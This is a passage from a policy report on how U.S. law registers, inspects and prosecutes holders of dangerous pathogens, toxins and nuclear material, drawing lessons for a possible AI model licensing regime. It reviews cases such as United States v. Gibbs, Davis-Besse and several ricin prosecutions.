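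Each laboratory must name a *responsible official* with the authority to make it comply. The official must be physically present at the site and must arrange an inspection of every registered space at least once a year. If the official leaves, the laboratory may keep its agents only if it appoints a replacement whom the agency has approved. This gives inspectors one person to hold accountable, and an AI law could require the same of a data center.

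#### Security risk assessments

The FBI must check the laboratory, its responsible official, anyone who owns at least half of it and everyone who will have access to the agents. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from the check on the institution and its head, but their staff are not. Access includes the ability to get hold of an agent, so an employee with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. Approval lasts at most three years.

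Applicants send the FBI a form, fingerprints and a photograph. Lying on the form is a separate felony. FBI staff then search criminal, immigration, military, mental health and counterterrorism records. If the search shows that the applicant is a restricted person, the agency must refuse access. It may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, of involvement with a violent organization or of being a foreign agent. Such a person can appeal, but the government may rely on evidence the applicant never sees, both in the department's review and in court.

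The system had a difficult start. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had received only 11 percent of the eventual 9,720 applications by the April 2003 deadline, and that 41 percent of them lacked information or legible fingerprints. On the final compliance date that November, 3,855 were still pending. By then CDC and APHIS had changed the rules to let people with complete applications work provisionally, but 908 applicants with incomplete ones could not have access to the agents. By mid-2004 the FBI had cleared the backlog and was usually deciding applications within 45 days.

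By December 2004, the FBI had closed 12,982 applications and classified 72 people as restricted, more than 50 of them because of felony convictions and none because of terrorism. Twenty appealed and six won. The figures are old. They are also hard to interpret, because few restricted people may want to work in such laboratories, or those who do may not apply because they expect to be rejected.

In 2003 the Defense Department asked to exempt 400 staff who already held security clearances from the FBI's assessment, but an interagency group refused because the law did not allow it. The inspector general found that investigators for a Top Secret clearance interview references and former spouses, whereas the FBI only searches records. Those records include some terrorism databases that clearance investigators did not routinely use.

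#### Transfers

Both the sender and the recipient normally need a certificate covering the particular agent, and CDC or APHIS must authorize each transfer beforehand. The authorization expires after 30 days and becomes void immediately if the facts supporting it change, such as the recipient's registration. The recipient must confirm receipt within two business days and must report a package that is more than 48 hours late.

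#### Tier 1

In July 2010 President Obama ordered the departments to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and to set stricter security rules for them. He also expressed concern in the order that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. The resulting *Tier 1* group includes the agents that cause anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. The latest revision added Nipah virus.

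A laboratory with a Tier 1 agent must assess the suitability of its staff before giving them access and keep doing so afterwards. It must also have procedures for employees to report concerns about themselves and each other, and brief them every year on insider threats. These duties address the weakness of the FBI's check, since a colleague may notice a change in behavior that no database records. Tier 1 laboratories also need at least three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm, and either a security response within 15 minutes or barriers strong enough to hold an intruder until help arrives. People who work unescorted with smallpox virus need a Top Secret clearance.

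#### Penalties short of prison

The health department's inspector general can impose civil penalties of up to $250,000 on individuals and $500,000 on organizations for breaking the program's rules. The accused can take the case to an administrative law judge. Section 175b does not make it a crime to neglect training or keep poor records, and in this respect the pathogen regime is milder than the nuclear one.

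The agencies can impose a stronger sanction by suspending or revoking a laboratory's registration when it fails to meet the rules or when they judge that public health requires it. The laboratory must then immediately stop all use of the agents, secure them and follow instructions for disposing of them. A revocation stays in force during an appeal. A decision by regulators can therefore make lawful possession a crime, because anyone who knowingly kept the agents against those instructions would risk prosecution for unregistered possession.

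### How agencies make and revise the lists

To decide whether to list an agent, the health department considers its effect on people exposed to it, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. The department must also consult other agencies and scientific experts. The Agriculture Department applies similar criteria under the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins*, including the effect on the sale of animal and plant products. The health department's main list has 36 entries. Another eight agents, including anthrax, are on both departments' lists.

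When an agency adds a pathogen to the list by regulation, it extends a five-year felony to everyone who holds that pathogen. It does not need the presidential approval that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required for a new nuclear material. The health department can give holders time to comply so that they do not immediately become criminals. When it added the SARS virus and two others in October 2012, it gave holders two months to declare them and gave laboratories new to the program until April 2013 to meet the full requirements.

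Congress told both departments to review their lists at least every two years, but revisions can take much longer. The most recent one began with a preliminary notice in 2020, CDC (2024) published detailed proposals in January 2024, and the departments issued final rules that December. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced that five agents would be removed in January 2025, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people. APHIS (2024) expected the change to speed up research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. Even with these delays, an agency's list is easier to correct than a number in a statute, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations.

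A laboratory can also ask for a weakened strain, such as one used in a vaccine, to be excluded from the lists, but the exclusion lapses if anyone restores the strain's virulence. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024), CDC has confirmed that certain changes to an excluded vaccine strain of Junín virus made it more dangerous, so the altered version is a select agent again. A licensing system for AI models would need a similar rule, because a developer can retrain a harmless model to do harmful things.

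Genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus is itself a select agent. The regulations define such material as molecules, so they do not cover a genetic sequence stored on a computer. Model weights are also computer data, so the select agent program offers no precedent for making it a crime to possess a file.

### What the lists leave out

A pathogen in its natural environment is not a select agent unless somebody has introduced, cultivated, collected or extracted it. Without this exclusion, a rancher who knew there was anthrax in pasture soil would be committing a felony. The same exclusion applies to the ten-year offense in section 175(b).

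Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories cannot register in advance for every disease a patient might have. They are exempt from registration for agents in specimens they receive for diagnosis, as long as they keep the agent secure, report it, and destroy it or transfer it lawfully. The usual deadline is seven days after identification, but they must immediately report the agents that cause anthrax, Ebola and several other diseases by telephone, fax or email. A hospital laboratory that knowingly kept a culture of a regulated agent for months would lose the exemption and might be guilty of unregistered possession.

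Licensed medicines and vaccines that contain listed agents are generally exempt, so a doctor does not have to join the program to use a product made from botulinum toxin. The health department can also suspend the requirements for 30 days for someone responding to a public health emergency, and can extend the suspension once for another 30 days.

Small quantities of some toxins fall outside the rules because researchers and doctors use them routinely. The limits range from one milligram to ten grams, depending on the toxin, and apply to the total that one lead researcher, treating physician, veterinarian or commercial supplier controls. A private individual outside these groups could not clearly claim the exclusion. Anyone who transfers a toxin under the exclusion must identify the recipient, document a legitimate need and report suspicious activity to CDC. Section 175 has no minimum quantity,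 so a person who keeps even a trace of toxin for use as a weapon can still face life in prison.

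## How do inspectors police license holders?

The NRC keeps two inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. Laboratories registered to keep select agents get slightly less than one visit a year on average. In both regimes, inspectors who find a problem usually tell the holder to fix it, and prosecutions are very rare.

### Inside a nuclear plant

The *resident inspectors* have offices at the plant. They watch tests and repairs, walk through the control room and read the plant's own log of problems. Visiting specialists examine subjects such as engineering, radiation protection and cybersecurity.

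Commission rules require a reactor operator to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as its own employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Anyone licensed to hold special nuclear material must let inspectors see the material, the premises and the records at all reasonable times. A manager who deliberately turned inspectors away could be prosecuted under section 2273(a).

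The NRC grades inspection findings at reactors by color, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red (high significance). Operators also submit performance data every quarter, and inspectors check it. Anything worse than green can bring extra inspections and, at the extreme, an order to shut down. Few plants come close to a shutdown order, and 90 of the 95 reactors rated for 2025 were in the top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. By the end of 2024, the agency had gone twelve years without a red finding, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*.

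The most demanding check is a staged attack on each plant every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 describes the method. Inspectors study the plant's defenses, run tabletop drills, and design attack scenarios with help from active-duty special operations troops. A mock force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core. A second team of guards defends against the mock force while the regular team continues to protect the plant.

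In 2025 the NRC judged 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It has judged eight exercises ineffective since 2018 and graded every resulting finding green. That seems mild for a failed defense, but the NRC keeps the details secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the grades were fair.

Two factories that process highly enriched uranium, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, face similar exercises, in which the mock attackers may try to steal the material as well. Inspectors also check material accounting, meaning whether measured stocks match the records.

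### Hospitals, factories and other small holders

Most nuclear license holders are much smaller than a power plant, such as hospitals, universities, and companies that use radioactive sources to look for cracks in welds. None of them has a resident inspector. The NRC has long set the time between inspections by risk, from about a year for the most hazardous uses to about five years for the least. Most states license and inspect these users themselves under agreements with the NRC, so the NRC's figures cover only part of the country.

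These small holders account for most of the serious violations. In 2025 the NRC took 71 *escalated* enforcement actions, meaning those above the lowest level, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Of these, 46 were against users of nuclear materials, 23 against reactors and two against fuel facilities. There are far more materials users than reactors, so these counts do not show that the average hospital is worse run than the average power plant.

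### Fewer hours, fewer findings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now inspecting reactors less. In 2025 it told inspectors to complete only the minimum number of checks under each procedure, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In March 2026 the commissioners voted for further cuts. Together with the 2025 changes and cuts to security inspections, the March cuts reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In April the NRC approved a security program that uses about half the previous resources.

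After 2028 the agency plans to stop running the mock attacks itself and instead watch one that the plant runs. Routine material accounting inspections at reactors, which used to happen every three years, will happen "as needed", according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The resident inspectors will stay. *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, puts the remaining inspection effort at more than 1,200 hours a year, presumably for each plant.

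The NRC justifies the cuts by saying that plants have performed better since the current system began in 2000, and that some kinds of inspection took many hours and found very little. But the number of findings depends partly on how hard inspectors look. During the pandemic in 2020, inspectors spent less time at plants and did fewer checks. The NRC's northeastern region issued an average of 2.7 low-level violations per reactor that year, and 5.7 in 2024. The NRC thinks the rise across its regions probably came from inspectors returning to plants and checking larger samples.

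Something similar may have happened in 2025. Security findings fell by 48 percent, while security inspections fell only from 180 to 162. The NRC attributes part of the drop in findings to its new approach to inspection. Counts from 2026 onward will be harder to compare with earlier ones, because the agency has also changed its test for what qualifies as a finding.

Escalated actions against reactors rose from 18 in 2024 to 23 in 2025, so lighter inspection has not obviously caused the agency to miss serious problems. But enforcement cases take months, so some of the 2025 actions must have come from earlier inspections.

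### Inside a laboratory

At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people approved to handle select agents. With so few institutions, it can visit every applicant before issuing a certificate. Each laboratory submits a list of its agents, staff, rooms and planned work, which inspectors check during the visit.

Approval can take a long time. The program had 15 applications to consider in 2024, only three of them new. It approved seven, including one from 2019. Two applicants withdrew, and six were still waiting at the end of the year.

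After laboratories register, CDC inspects those whose agents threaten people, and the Agriculture Department inspects those whose agents threaten only animals or plants. The agencies usually inspect together if a laboratory has both kinds of agent. Of the 196 inspections in 2024, CDC conducted 119, the Agriculture Department 24, and the two agencies 53 jointly. Inspectors may arrive unannounced and may copy records.

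Most of the 2024 visits (141) were *verification* inspections, in which inspectors look at the riskiest parts of a registration and often check whether the laboratory has fixed earlier problems. Another 24 were for renewals, which typically happen every three years. For these, inspectors go through every registered room and document. Five were for new applicants.

Program managers, and sometimes lawyers, review the inspectors' observations so that laboratories are treated consistently. The laboratory should receive a report within 30 business days, or within 10 if there is an urgent threat to health or security. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) issued ten urgent findings to four institutions. In 2025 there were two.

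The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) issued 164 inspection reports in 2025, down from 197 in 2024. This implies about 169 inspections in 2025, after adjusting for reports carried over between years. A federal shutdown limited the program's work for 43 days in fall 2025.

The program does not publish a total for ordinary findings in these reports, so an outsider cannot tell how many problems a typical visit uncovers. The NRC is considerably more open about this.

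The program publishes better figures on the people it screens. It granted 4,210 approvals for access in 2024, and the FBI identified 18 applicants as restricted persons. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had a serious criminal conviction, three were unlawful drug users, one had a mental health finding and one was under indictment. Four appealed and lost. The refusal rate was under half a percent, close to the rate in the program's first two years.

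### The enforcement ladder

Both regimes have a series of responses that become more severe, and most cases end at the mildest.

When an inspector finds a violation outside the reactor color system, the NRC assigns it one of four severity levels. Level I covers violations that had or could have had serious consequences, and Level IV covers those that are more than minor but have little potential for harm. If the holder corrects a Level IV violation, the agency normally just records it in the inspection report.

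If a laboratory's problems are serious or keep recurring, the select agent program lets it volunteer for a *corrective action plan*, with target dates that the program monitors. A laboratory that declines has 30 days to fix the problems or risk losing its registration.

The NRC's nearest equivalent is mediation, which produces a binding order recording the company's promises. Curium, a maker of medical isotopes, reached such an agreement in 2024 after a shipping cask was released with a highly contaminated part inside, spreading contamination across its site. Curium agreed to overhaul its procedures, and the NRC dropped ten apparent violations and did not impose a fine.

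The NRC usually responds to a violation at Level III or above with a formal *notice of violation*. It normally waives the fine if the violation was not willful, the holder has had no similar violation in the past two years or two inspections, and the holder has corrected the problem. To avoid a fine for a repeat violation, the holder must also have found the problem itself. The NRC regards a high share of notices without fines as a good sign, because it suggests that companies catch their own mistakes. That interpretation is too generous, since a first offender can avoid a fine even when an inspector found the problem.

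The next response is a civil penalty of up to $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). In practice the amounts are far smaller. The NRC's *News Releases* (2025) for July 2025 list proposed penalties of $9,000 against the aluminum company Alcoa and $36,000 against a heart clinic. The twelve penalties the NRC proposed that year totaled $203,400, less than the maximum for a single violation on a single day.

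The next step is to suspend or revoke the license or registration, which stops the holder's work. If the problem is local, the select agent program can suspend just part of a registration.

The last step is a referral to prosecutors. The NRC has its own criminal investigators, who look into suspected deliberate violations and work with the Justice Department. The select agent program notifies the FBI of security problems and of every lost or stolen agent.

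The figures for 2024 show how few cases reach the later steps.

| Step | NRC, 2024 | Select agent program, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor violations | 154 at materials users; an average of about 5 to 11 per reactor, depending on the region | No total published |
| Agreed plan or order | 3 orders after mediation | 1 new corrective action plan |
| Notice of serious violation, no fine | 54 | No separate figure |
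| Civil penalty | 14 proposed, $188,000 in total | 1 referral for a possible penalty |
| Suspension or revocation | None; 1 person barred from licensed work | None |
| Criminal matters | Investigators found willful violations in 9 cases and not in 41 | 14 notifications to the FBI |

The criminal figures are for suspicions and investigations, few of which lead to charges. The NRC closed 62 investigations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and its *Office of Investigations Annual Report* mentions one prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act among the year's highlights. Of the select agent program's 14 notifications to the FBI, eight concerned losses that turned out to be record-keeping problems, such as a vial that somebody had used without updating the inventory, and one concerned a suspicious email.

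Some conduct that sounds criminal leads only to a modest civil penalty. In 2024 the NRC proposed a $45,000 penalty against International Isotopes for importing, receiving and transferring special nuclear material outside the terms of its licenses. Such a violation could be a crime under section 57 if it were willful.

Willful violations do not always lead to harsher results. The company Mistras faced an apparent violation for willfully falsifying calibration certificates for equipment that nuclear plants use. It settled through mediation and paid no fine.

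One possible reason the NRC seldom uses its strongest powers is that license holders mostly comply, partly because losing a license would cost them far more than any fine. The operator of a billion-dollar reactor has a strong reason to cooperate long before anyone threatens prosecution. Another is that regulators are reluctant to punish companies they deal with every week. The statistics fit both explanations, so the cases in which inspection failed are more informative.

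### Where inspection failed

In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella*, then a select agent, after helping to clean a chamber used for infecting animals. The university was supposed to report the infection to CDC but did not, and routine inspection did not uncover it. It came to light in 2007 after a small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, obtained university records through a public records request. CDC then suspended all of the university's select agent work, and inspectors found many more violations. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

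CDC used its powers forcefully once it knew what had happened, but it relied on the university to report the accident. The program still depends heavily on such reports. It received 83 reports of accidental releases from registered institutions in 2024. An inspector can discover an unreported release only if the laboratory has left some trace of it, such as a medical record.

The Army's failure was different. Its laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories for research and for testing detection equipment. In 2015 a commercial laboratory found live spores in a sample. The Army had been sending live spores to recipients across the United States and abroad for about a decade.

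Dugway was a registered laboratory subject to inspection, but its staff believed the spores were dead. Dead spores are not select agents, so the spores left the control system as harmless material. Inspectors who checked freezers, locks and inventories would have found nothing unusual. The agencies later added rules on how laboratories must prove that an agent is inactive. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if it exempted models whose developers said they had removed the dangerous abilities.

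The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the nuclear licensing system by applying for a license to buy radioactive material in the name of a fake company. In 2007 it received one, which covered industrial radioactive sources but not plutonium or enriched uranium. The NRC tightened its checks on new applicants, but GAO obtained another license for a fake company in later tests.

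A fake company with a real license is harder to catch than an ordinary smuggler, because suppliers who check the license will see nothing wrong. The select agent program visits every applicant before approving it, which would stop many fake companies from getting a license. Such visits are easier for a program with three new applications a year than for nuclear regulators, who receive many more.

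### Holders who never registered

Inspection works best on holders who have registered their location with the government. An inspector can check a laboratory's inventory against the contents of its freezers and its training records against its staff list, then return a year later to see whether anything has changed. This makes it risky for a registered holder to cut corners for long, particularly in a large organization where many employees would know about it and might speak up.

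Inspectors choose sites from a list of registered license holders, so inspections don't catch someone who has never applied. The select agent program also receives reports of agents at unregistered sites, but mainly from people who are obeying the law. In 2024, unregistered clinical and diagnostic laboratories submitted 23 percent of the reports to CDC of agents found in specimens, and 44 percent of those to the Agriculture Department. They also submitted 190 of the 273 reports of accidental releases, and they employed 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up. Most of the known exposures therefore happened in places that inspectors have no routine reason to visit.

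There is much less information about illegal holders. The government's confidential hotlines for reporting safety and security problems with select agents have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015. The program has received no report of a seizure by federal law enforcement since 2015, even though prosecutors brought the ricin charge in *United States v. Gibbs* during that period. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of how many illegal holders there are.

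Inspecting lawful holders can still obstruct unlawful ones indirectly, if the material has to come from a lawful source. Nobody can enrich uranium at home, so anyone who wants enriched uranium must get it from a plant, a laboratory or a smuggler who obtained it from one. Guarding and inspecting those sites protects against thieves as well as careless owners. This is much less true of pathogens and toxins. Ricin comes from castor beans, which anyone can grow, and an inspector could visit every registered laboratory in the country without learning that someone was extracting it at home.

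## Who has been prosecuted, and for what?

Federal prosecutors seldom charge anyone with unlicensed or unregistered possession. In nearly all known cases of unregistered possession, the defendant made ricin at home. In nuclear cases, prosecutors have mostly charged trafficking, disclosing secrets or lying to the government. The pathogen case most useful to anyone drafting an AI law ended without a conviction because the health department had renumbered its rules and Congress had not updated the statute to match.

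### How the ricin charge in *United States v. Gibbs* failed

In January 2017 police in Fannin County, Georgia, stopped William Christopher Gibbs for running a stop sign and found a bag of seeds in his glove compartment. They returned the seeds and let him go with a warning. Two weeks later Gibbs drove to a hospital, afraid he had exposed himself to ricin, and a bottle in his car tested positive for it. A grand jury charged him with knowingly possessing an unregistered select agent, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019). Gibbs had associated himself online with a white supremacist sect, but prosecutors never said what they thought he planned to do with the ricin, according to WSOC-TV's *Ricin charges dropped against Georgia white supremacist* (2018).

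His lawyers relied on the health department's renumbering of its rules in March 2005. The crime of unregistered possession takes its definition of "select agent" from subsection (a) of section 175b, the ban on restricted persons, and that subsection cited the lists in sections 73.4 and 73.5 of the rules. The citation was correct when Congress wrote it in December 2004. Three months later the department deleted section 73.3, a general prohibition it considered redundant, and the lists became sections 73.3 and 73.4.

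| Section of the rules | Contents in December 2004 | Contents after the 2005 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 73.3 | General prohibition | Main list, including ricin, Ebola and plague |
| 73.4 (cited by Congress) | Main list | Shared list, including anthrax |
| 73.5 (cited by Congress) | Shared list | Exemptions from the main list |
| 73.6 | Exemptions | Exemptions from the shared list |

Read literally, section 175b no longer covered anything on the main list. A felon with a vial of plague bacteria had escaped the ban on restricted persons along with everyone else. (Smallpox was on the main list too, but Congress had created a separate crime for it in the same 2004 act.)

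The department's misplaced note about section 175b apparently came from an outdated copy of the statute. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), the notice announcing the new rules, described the crime as based on the list in the old appendix, which Congress had stopped citing three months earlier.

Prosecutors called the mismatch a clerical error and said that excluding ricin would be absurd. Judge Richard Story disagreed and dismissed the charge on September 21, 2018. Courts treat a definition as complete when it uses the word "means" rather than "includes." Congress had used "means" to define "select agent," and neither of the cited sections mentioned ricin.

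Story also suggested that Congress, which had left the text unchanged for 14 years, might have decided that merely possessing ricin did not deserve a federal charge. The national security blog emptywheel rejected this in *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist, Judge Throws Enforcement of Bioterrorism* (2018), because Congress would then have had to decide the same about every other agent on the main list. The blog is right about that, but the ruling did not depend on the suggestion. Story gave a better reason in a passage that a congresswoman later read to the House, which was that citizens should have "fair and clear warning" of what is criminal (Congressional Record, 2019).

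By then Gibbs had spent 20 months in jail, according to the Associated Press' *Judge rules North Georgia man's ricin possession didn't break law* (2018). He stayed there on a county charge of reckless conduct and a probation violation. Story noted in a footnote that possessing ricin for use as a weapon was still a crime under section 175(a). That charge would have required evidence of a purpose prosecutors had never described. The ten-year offense in section 175(b), which covers possession that no peaceful purpose justifies, seems to fit the case better, but two weeks after the ruling emptywheel had seen no new charge.

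Congress corrected the citation ten months after the dismissal, in the Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019. The Congressional Budget Office expected the correction to affect relatively few cases.

The mistake had lasted 14 years, and prosecutors had won convictions during that time. Daniel Milzman, a Georgetown University student who kept a bag of ricin in his dormitory room, pleaded guilty to unregistered possession in 2014 and was sentenced to a year and a day, according to the Justice Department. Story's ruling did not bind other courts, but on his reading, section 175b did not forbid what Milzman had admitted to. The Justice Department's *Little Rock Man Indicted After Producing Deadly Toxin Ricin* (2018), which announced another ricin indictment that March, cited the correct regulation, section 73.3, although the statute did not mention that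 section.

A defect this basic can persist when cases are rare and defendants plead guilty, because nobody has much reason to read the definitions closely. An AI licensing crime would depend at least as heavily on an agency's technical definitions. Congress could avoid this failure by citing the law that authorizes the agency's list instead of the list's regulation number, which can change.

### Outsiders

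Most of the pathogen defendants had no connection to a registered laboratory. Betty Miller, who lived in a Vermont retirement community, made ricin and tested it on other residents to see whether it worked before taking it herself. None of them suffered permanent injury, according to VTDigger (2018). She pleaded guilty to unregistered possession, and 15 days before the Gibbs dismissal the judge sentenced her to time served, five years of probation and a $10,000 fine.

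Prosecutors have used the repaired law, or a very similar one, against Russell Vane, a Marine Corps veteran in Virginia who made ricin from castor beans at home. He pleaded guilty to illegal possession in August 2024 (WTVR, *Military veteran from Virginia pleads guilty to illegal possession of ricin*, 2024).

Sentences are much longer when prosecutors can prove that the defendant wanted a weapon. Ray Adams and Samuel Crump received ten years each for a plot to kill federal officials with ricin, according to the Justice Department's *North Georgia Men Sentenced For Plot To Possess A Deadly Biological Toxin*. The appeals court in Crump's case held that the law gave fair warning to someone who has castor beans, knows how to extract the ricin and intends to kill with it. Pascale Ferrier's sentence was about 20 times as long as Milzman's. She received 262 months, or nearly 22 years, for mailing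 homemade ricin to the White House and to eight Texas law enforcement officials, according to the Justice Department.

Before Congress created the possession offenses, prosecutors had to charge other crimes. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white supremacist ties, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail in 1995 and misrepresented his laboratory to the supplier. Possessing the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months of probation. The case helped persuade Congress to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996.

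Prosecutors can also bring fraud charges against people who are no danger to anyone. Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, used common bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. When his wife died of heart failure in 2004, emergency workers noticed laboratory equipment in the house, and federal agents opened a bioterrorism investigation. They found no select agents, but a grand jury charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud because a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh had bought him $256 worth of bacteria through the university's account. A judge dismissed the indictment in 2008. The clear list of controlled agents protected Kurtz from a possession charge, but he still went through four years of litigation.

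The main nuclear case against an outsider grew out of a drug investigation. Takeshi Ebisawa, whom prosecutors described as a leader in the yakuza, Japan's organized crime syndicates, introduced an undercover Drug Enforcement Administration agent to his network. In 2020 he began offering the agent nuclear material, and the agent brought in a colleague who posed as an Iranian general. Ebisawa wanted to trade the material for weapons, including surface-to-air missiles, on behalf of an insurgent group in Burma.

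In February 2022, one of Ebisawa's associates showed the agent two plastic containers of yellow powder in a hotel room in Thailand. The associate described the powders as thorium and "yellowcake", a refined form of natural uranium, and said that the group had more than 2,000 kilograms of thorium and 100 kilograms of yellowcake. According to the Justice Department, an American laboratory found detectable quantities of uranium, thorium and plutonium in both samples, and the plutonium was weapons-grade. The announcements do not give the amounts, and a detectable quantity can be very small.

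Ebisawa pleaded guilty in January 2025 to six counts, including nuclear trafficking, and in March 2026 a judge sentenced him to 20 years, according to the DEA's *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* (2026). The other counts concerned heroin, methamphetamine, weapons and money laundering, and some carried a possible life sentence, so the 20-year sentence does not show what a court would impose for nuclear trafficking alone.

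### Insiders

Few careless insiders have faced charges, because it is hard to prove that they acted willfully. The usual response is civil enforcement, as when Texas A&M failed to report an infection. The main exception is Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, though by the end his case had little to do with carelessness.

In January 2003 Butler reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. FBI agents came to the campus and questioned him, and he signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, which he later took back. Prosecutors charged him with 69 counts. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the plague charges, but convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the proper permission and labeling, and 44 concerned research contract money he had kept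 from the university. He was sentenced to two years in prison, and the case alarmed other scientists. Unregistered possession became a crime only weeks after he reported the loss, so prosecutors could hardly have charged him with it.

More recent cases against university researchers involve organisms that are not select agents. In June 2025 prosecutors charged Yunqing Jian, a researcher at the University of Michigan, and her boyfriend over samples of *Fusarium graminearum*, a fungus that attacks wheat and barley. Jian pleaded guilty that November to smuggling and making false statements, was sentenced to time served, and left the country under a deportation order. Chengxuan Han, a visiting researcher, had a similar outcome after mailing concealed material related to roundworms. In December 2025 prosecutors charged a postdoctoral researcher at Indiana University with smuggling material derived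 from the common bacterium *E. coli*.

In the fungus case, the missing permission was an import permit from the Agriculture Department. The federal smuggling statute makes breaking import rules a felony punishable by up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for keeping unregistered Ebola virus. Prosecutors can bring a smuggling charge even if the organism is not on the select agent list.

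Insiders in nuclear cases have mostly acted deliberately. Roy Oakley worked for a contractor at a closed uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In January 2007 he handed pieces of "barrier", the porous material that separates uranium isotopes, to someone who was part of an FBI sting. The Justice Department's *Former Oak Ridge Bechtel Jacobs Employee Charged with Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2007) lists two charges, one for taking government property and one for disclosing Restricted Data, the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons and material. CBS News' *FBI Sting Nabs Janitor Selling Nuke Parts* reported that he pleaded guilty to the second in January 2009 under a deal for six years in prison.

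The licensing crimes probably did not fit Oakley's conduct. Barrier is not special nuclear material, and Congress excluded enrichment plants from the facilities that section 101 generally covers. Prosecutors argued instead that the hardware embodied secret data, so handing it over disclosed that data. The same approach might suit stolen model weights better than a possession offense, if the government had first made the weights secret by law. The Justice Department's *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty* describes a more conventional secrets case, in which a scientist and his wife passed weapons data to a man they believed was a Venezuelan official.

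Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer, broke a licensing rule while consulting for China General Nuclear Power Company, China's largest nuclear power company. From 1997 to 2016 he recruited and paid experts in the United States to help the company design reactor components and fuel, and to check its reactor software. None of them had the Energy Department's authorization. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Pleads Guilty to Violating the Atomic Energy Act*, he admitted conspiring to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad. A court sentenced him to two years in prison in 2017.

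Ho's customer was building civilian power plants, but reactors make plutonium as they run, so the rule on foreign production covers help with reactor technology. His case is the closest existing model for prosecuting someone who secretly helps a foreign company train a frontier model. The government did not indict him until 19 years after the conspiracy began, so such help can continue for years unnoticed, or at least without charges.

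### People who lied to the regulator

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. A stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the cooling water. The previous autumn, the NRC had wanted plants with this design to check their lids for cracks. Davis-Besse had persuaded the agency to let it run until February, partly by overstating how thorough its past inspections had been.

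The operating company, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, paid the NRC a civil penalty of $5.45 million, by far the largest the agency had imposed. In 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors charged two employees and a contractor with making or concealing false statements to the government. Juries convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, and Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, and acquitted the contractor, Rodney Cook. Geisen and Siemaszko received probation and fines of a few thousand dollars.

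The maximum sentence for a false statement is five years, compared with two for willfully breaking a Commission rule under section 2273(a). A lie is also easier to explain to a jury than a breach of a technical requirement, so prosecutors have little reason to use the nuclear statute in cases like this one.

Proving what an engineer knew was still difficult. The NRC separately banned Geisen from nuclear work, but one of its licensing boards overturned the ban on appeal because the agency's staff had not proved that he knew the statements were false. The jury that convicted him had heard much of the same evidence, but the judge had also allowed it to convict if Geisen deliberately avoided learning the truth. An AI developer's account of its safety tests could raise the same problem, since the manager who signs it may have seen only a summary.

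### Has anyone been convicted of unlicensed nuclear possession?

The cases fall under a wide range of statutes, and in many of them the defendant's lack of a license or registration was legally irrelevant.

| Defendants | Crime charged | Section of the U.S. Code | Did lack of permission matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, Milzman, Miller, Vane | Unregistered possession of ricin | 18 U.S.C. 175b | Yes |
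| Adams, Crump, Ferrier | Biological weapons offenses | 18 U.S.C. 175 | No |
| Harris, Kurtz | Mail or wire fraud | 18 U.S.C. 1341 and 1343 | No |
| Butler | Mostly theft and fraud | Several | For the Tanzania shipment |
| Jian | Smuggling, false statements | 18 U.S.C. 545 and 1001 | Yes, an import permit |
| Ebisawa | International trafficking of nuclear materials | 18 U.S.C. 831 | Yes, but not a Commission license as such |
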